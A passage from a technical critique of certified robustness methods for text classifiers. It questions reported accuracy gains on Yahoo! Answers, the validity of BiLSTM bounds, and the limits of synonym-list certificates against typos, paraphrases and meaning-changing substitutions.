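| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 2026 | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
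| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 2025 | 73.0% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 2026 | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

The reported gain of 23.4 points on Yahoo! Answers becomes a loss of about 10 points. By the same calculation, the 2026 method did worse in all 12 combinations of dataset, model and attack. A penalty on strong responses might also flatten the probabilities that guide the attacks, so testers should attack these models after temperature scaling as well.

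For the BiLSTM, both papers calculate the bound only for the last step in each reading direction. An early word affects the output through many steps, so this bound does not prove that changing the word is harmless.

These models are also very small. The BiLSTM has 64 hidden units per direction and about 190,000 trained weights in its recurrent layer. An open language model with 8 billion parameters is more than 40,000 times as large. In the 2025 tests that put a BiLSTM or CNN on top of BERT, BERT only supplied fixed word vectors. A bound on the small network does not limit how far a changed word can move BERT's vectors. Certifying an instructed model would also require a proof about generated text, where an answer depends on a series of token choices.

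### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate based on synonym lists does not cover unlisted words, typing errors, insertions or deletions. Paraphrases are even harder to cover, because they can change a text's length and order, and no list could contain every way to reword it.

The list may also contain words that change the correct answer. Chiang and Lee found that few of a word's nearest neighbours in synonym-aware embeddings are synonyms, although Jia and colleagues also used a language model to remove implausible substitutes. If "violin" is on the list for "guitar", a certificate for an entailment pair may prove that the model is overstable, meaning that it ignores a difference that matters. A proof that covers changes to any three words has the same problem in sentiment analysis, since changing one word can turn "a good film" into "a bad film". People should therefore check a sample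 of the allowed edits, as they would the output of an attack, before a developer trains a model for certification.
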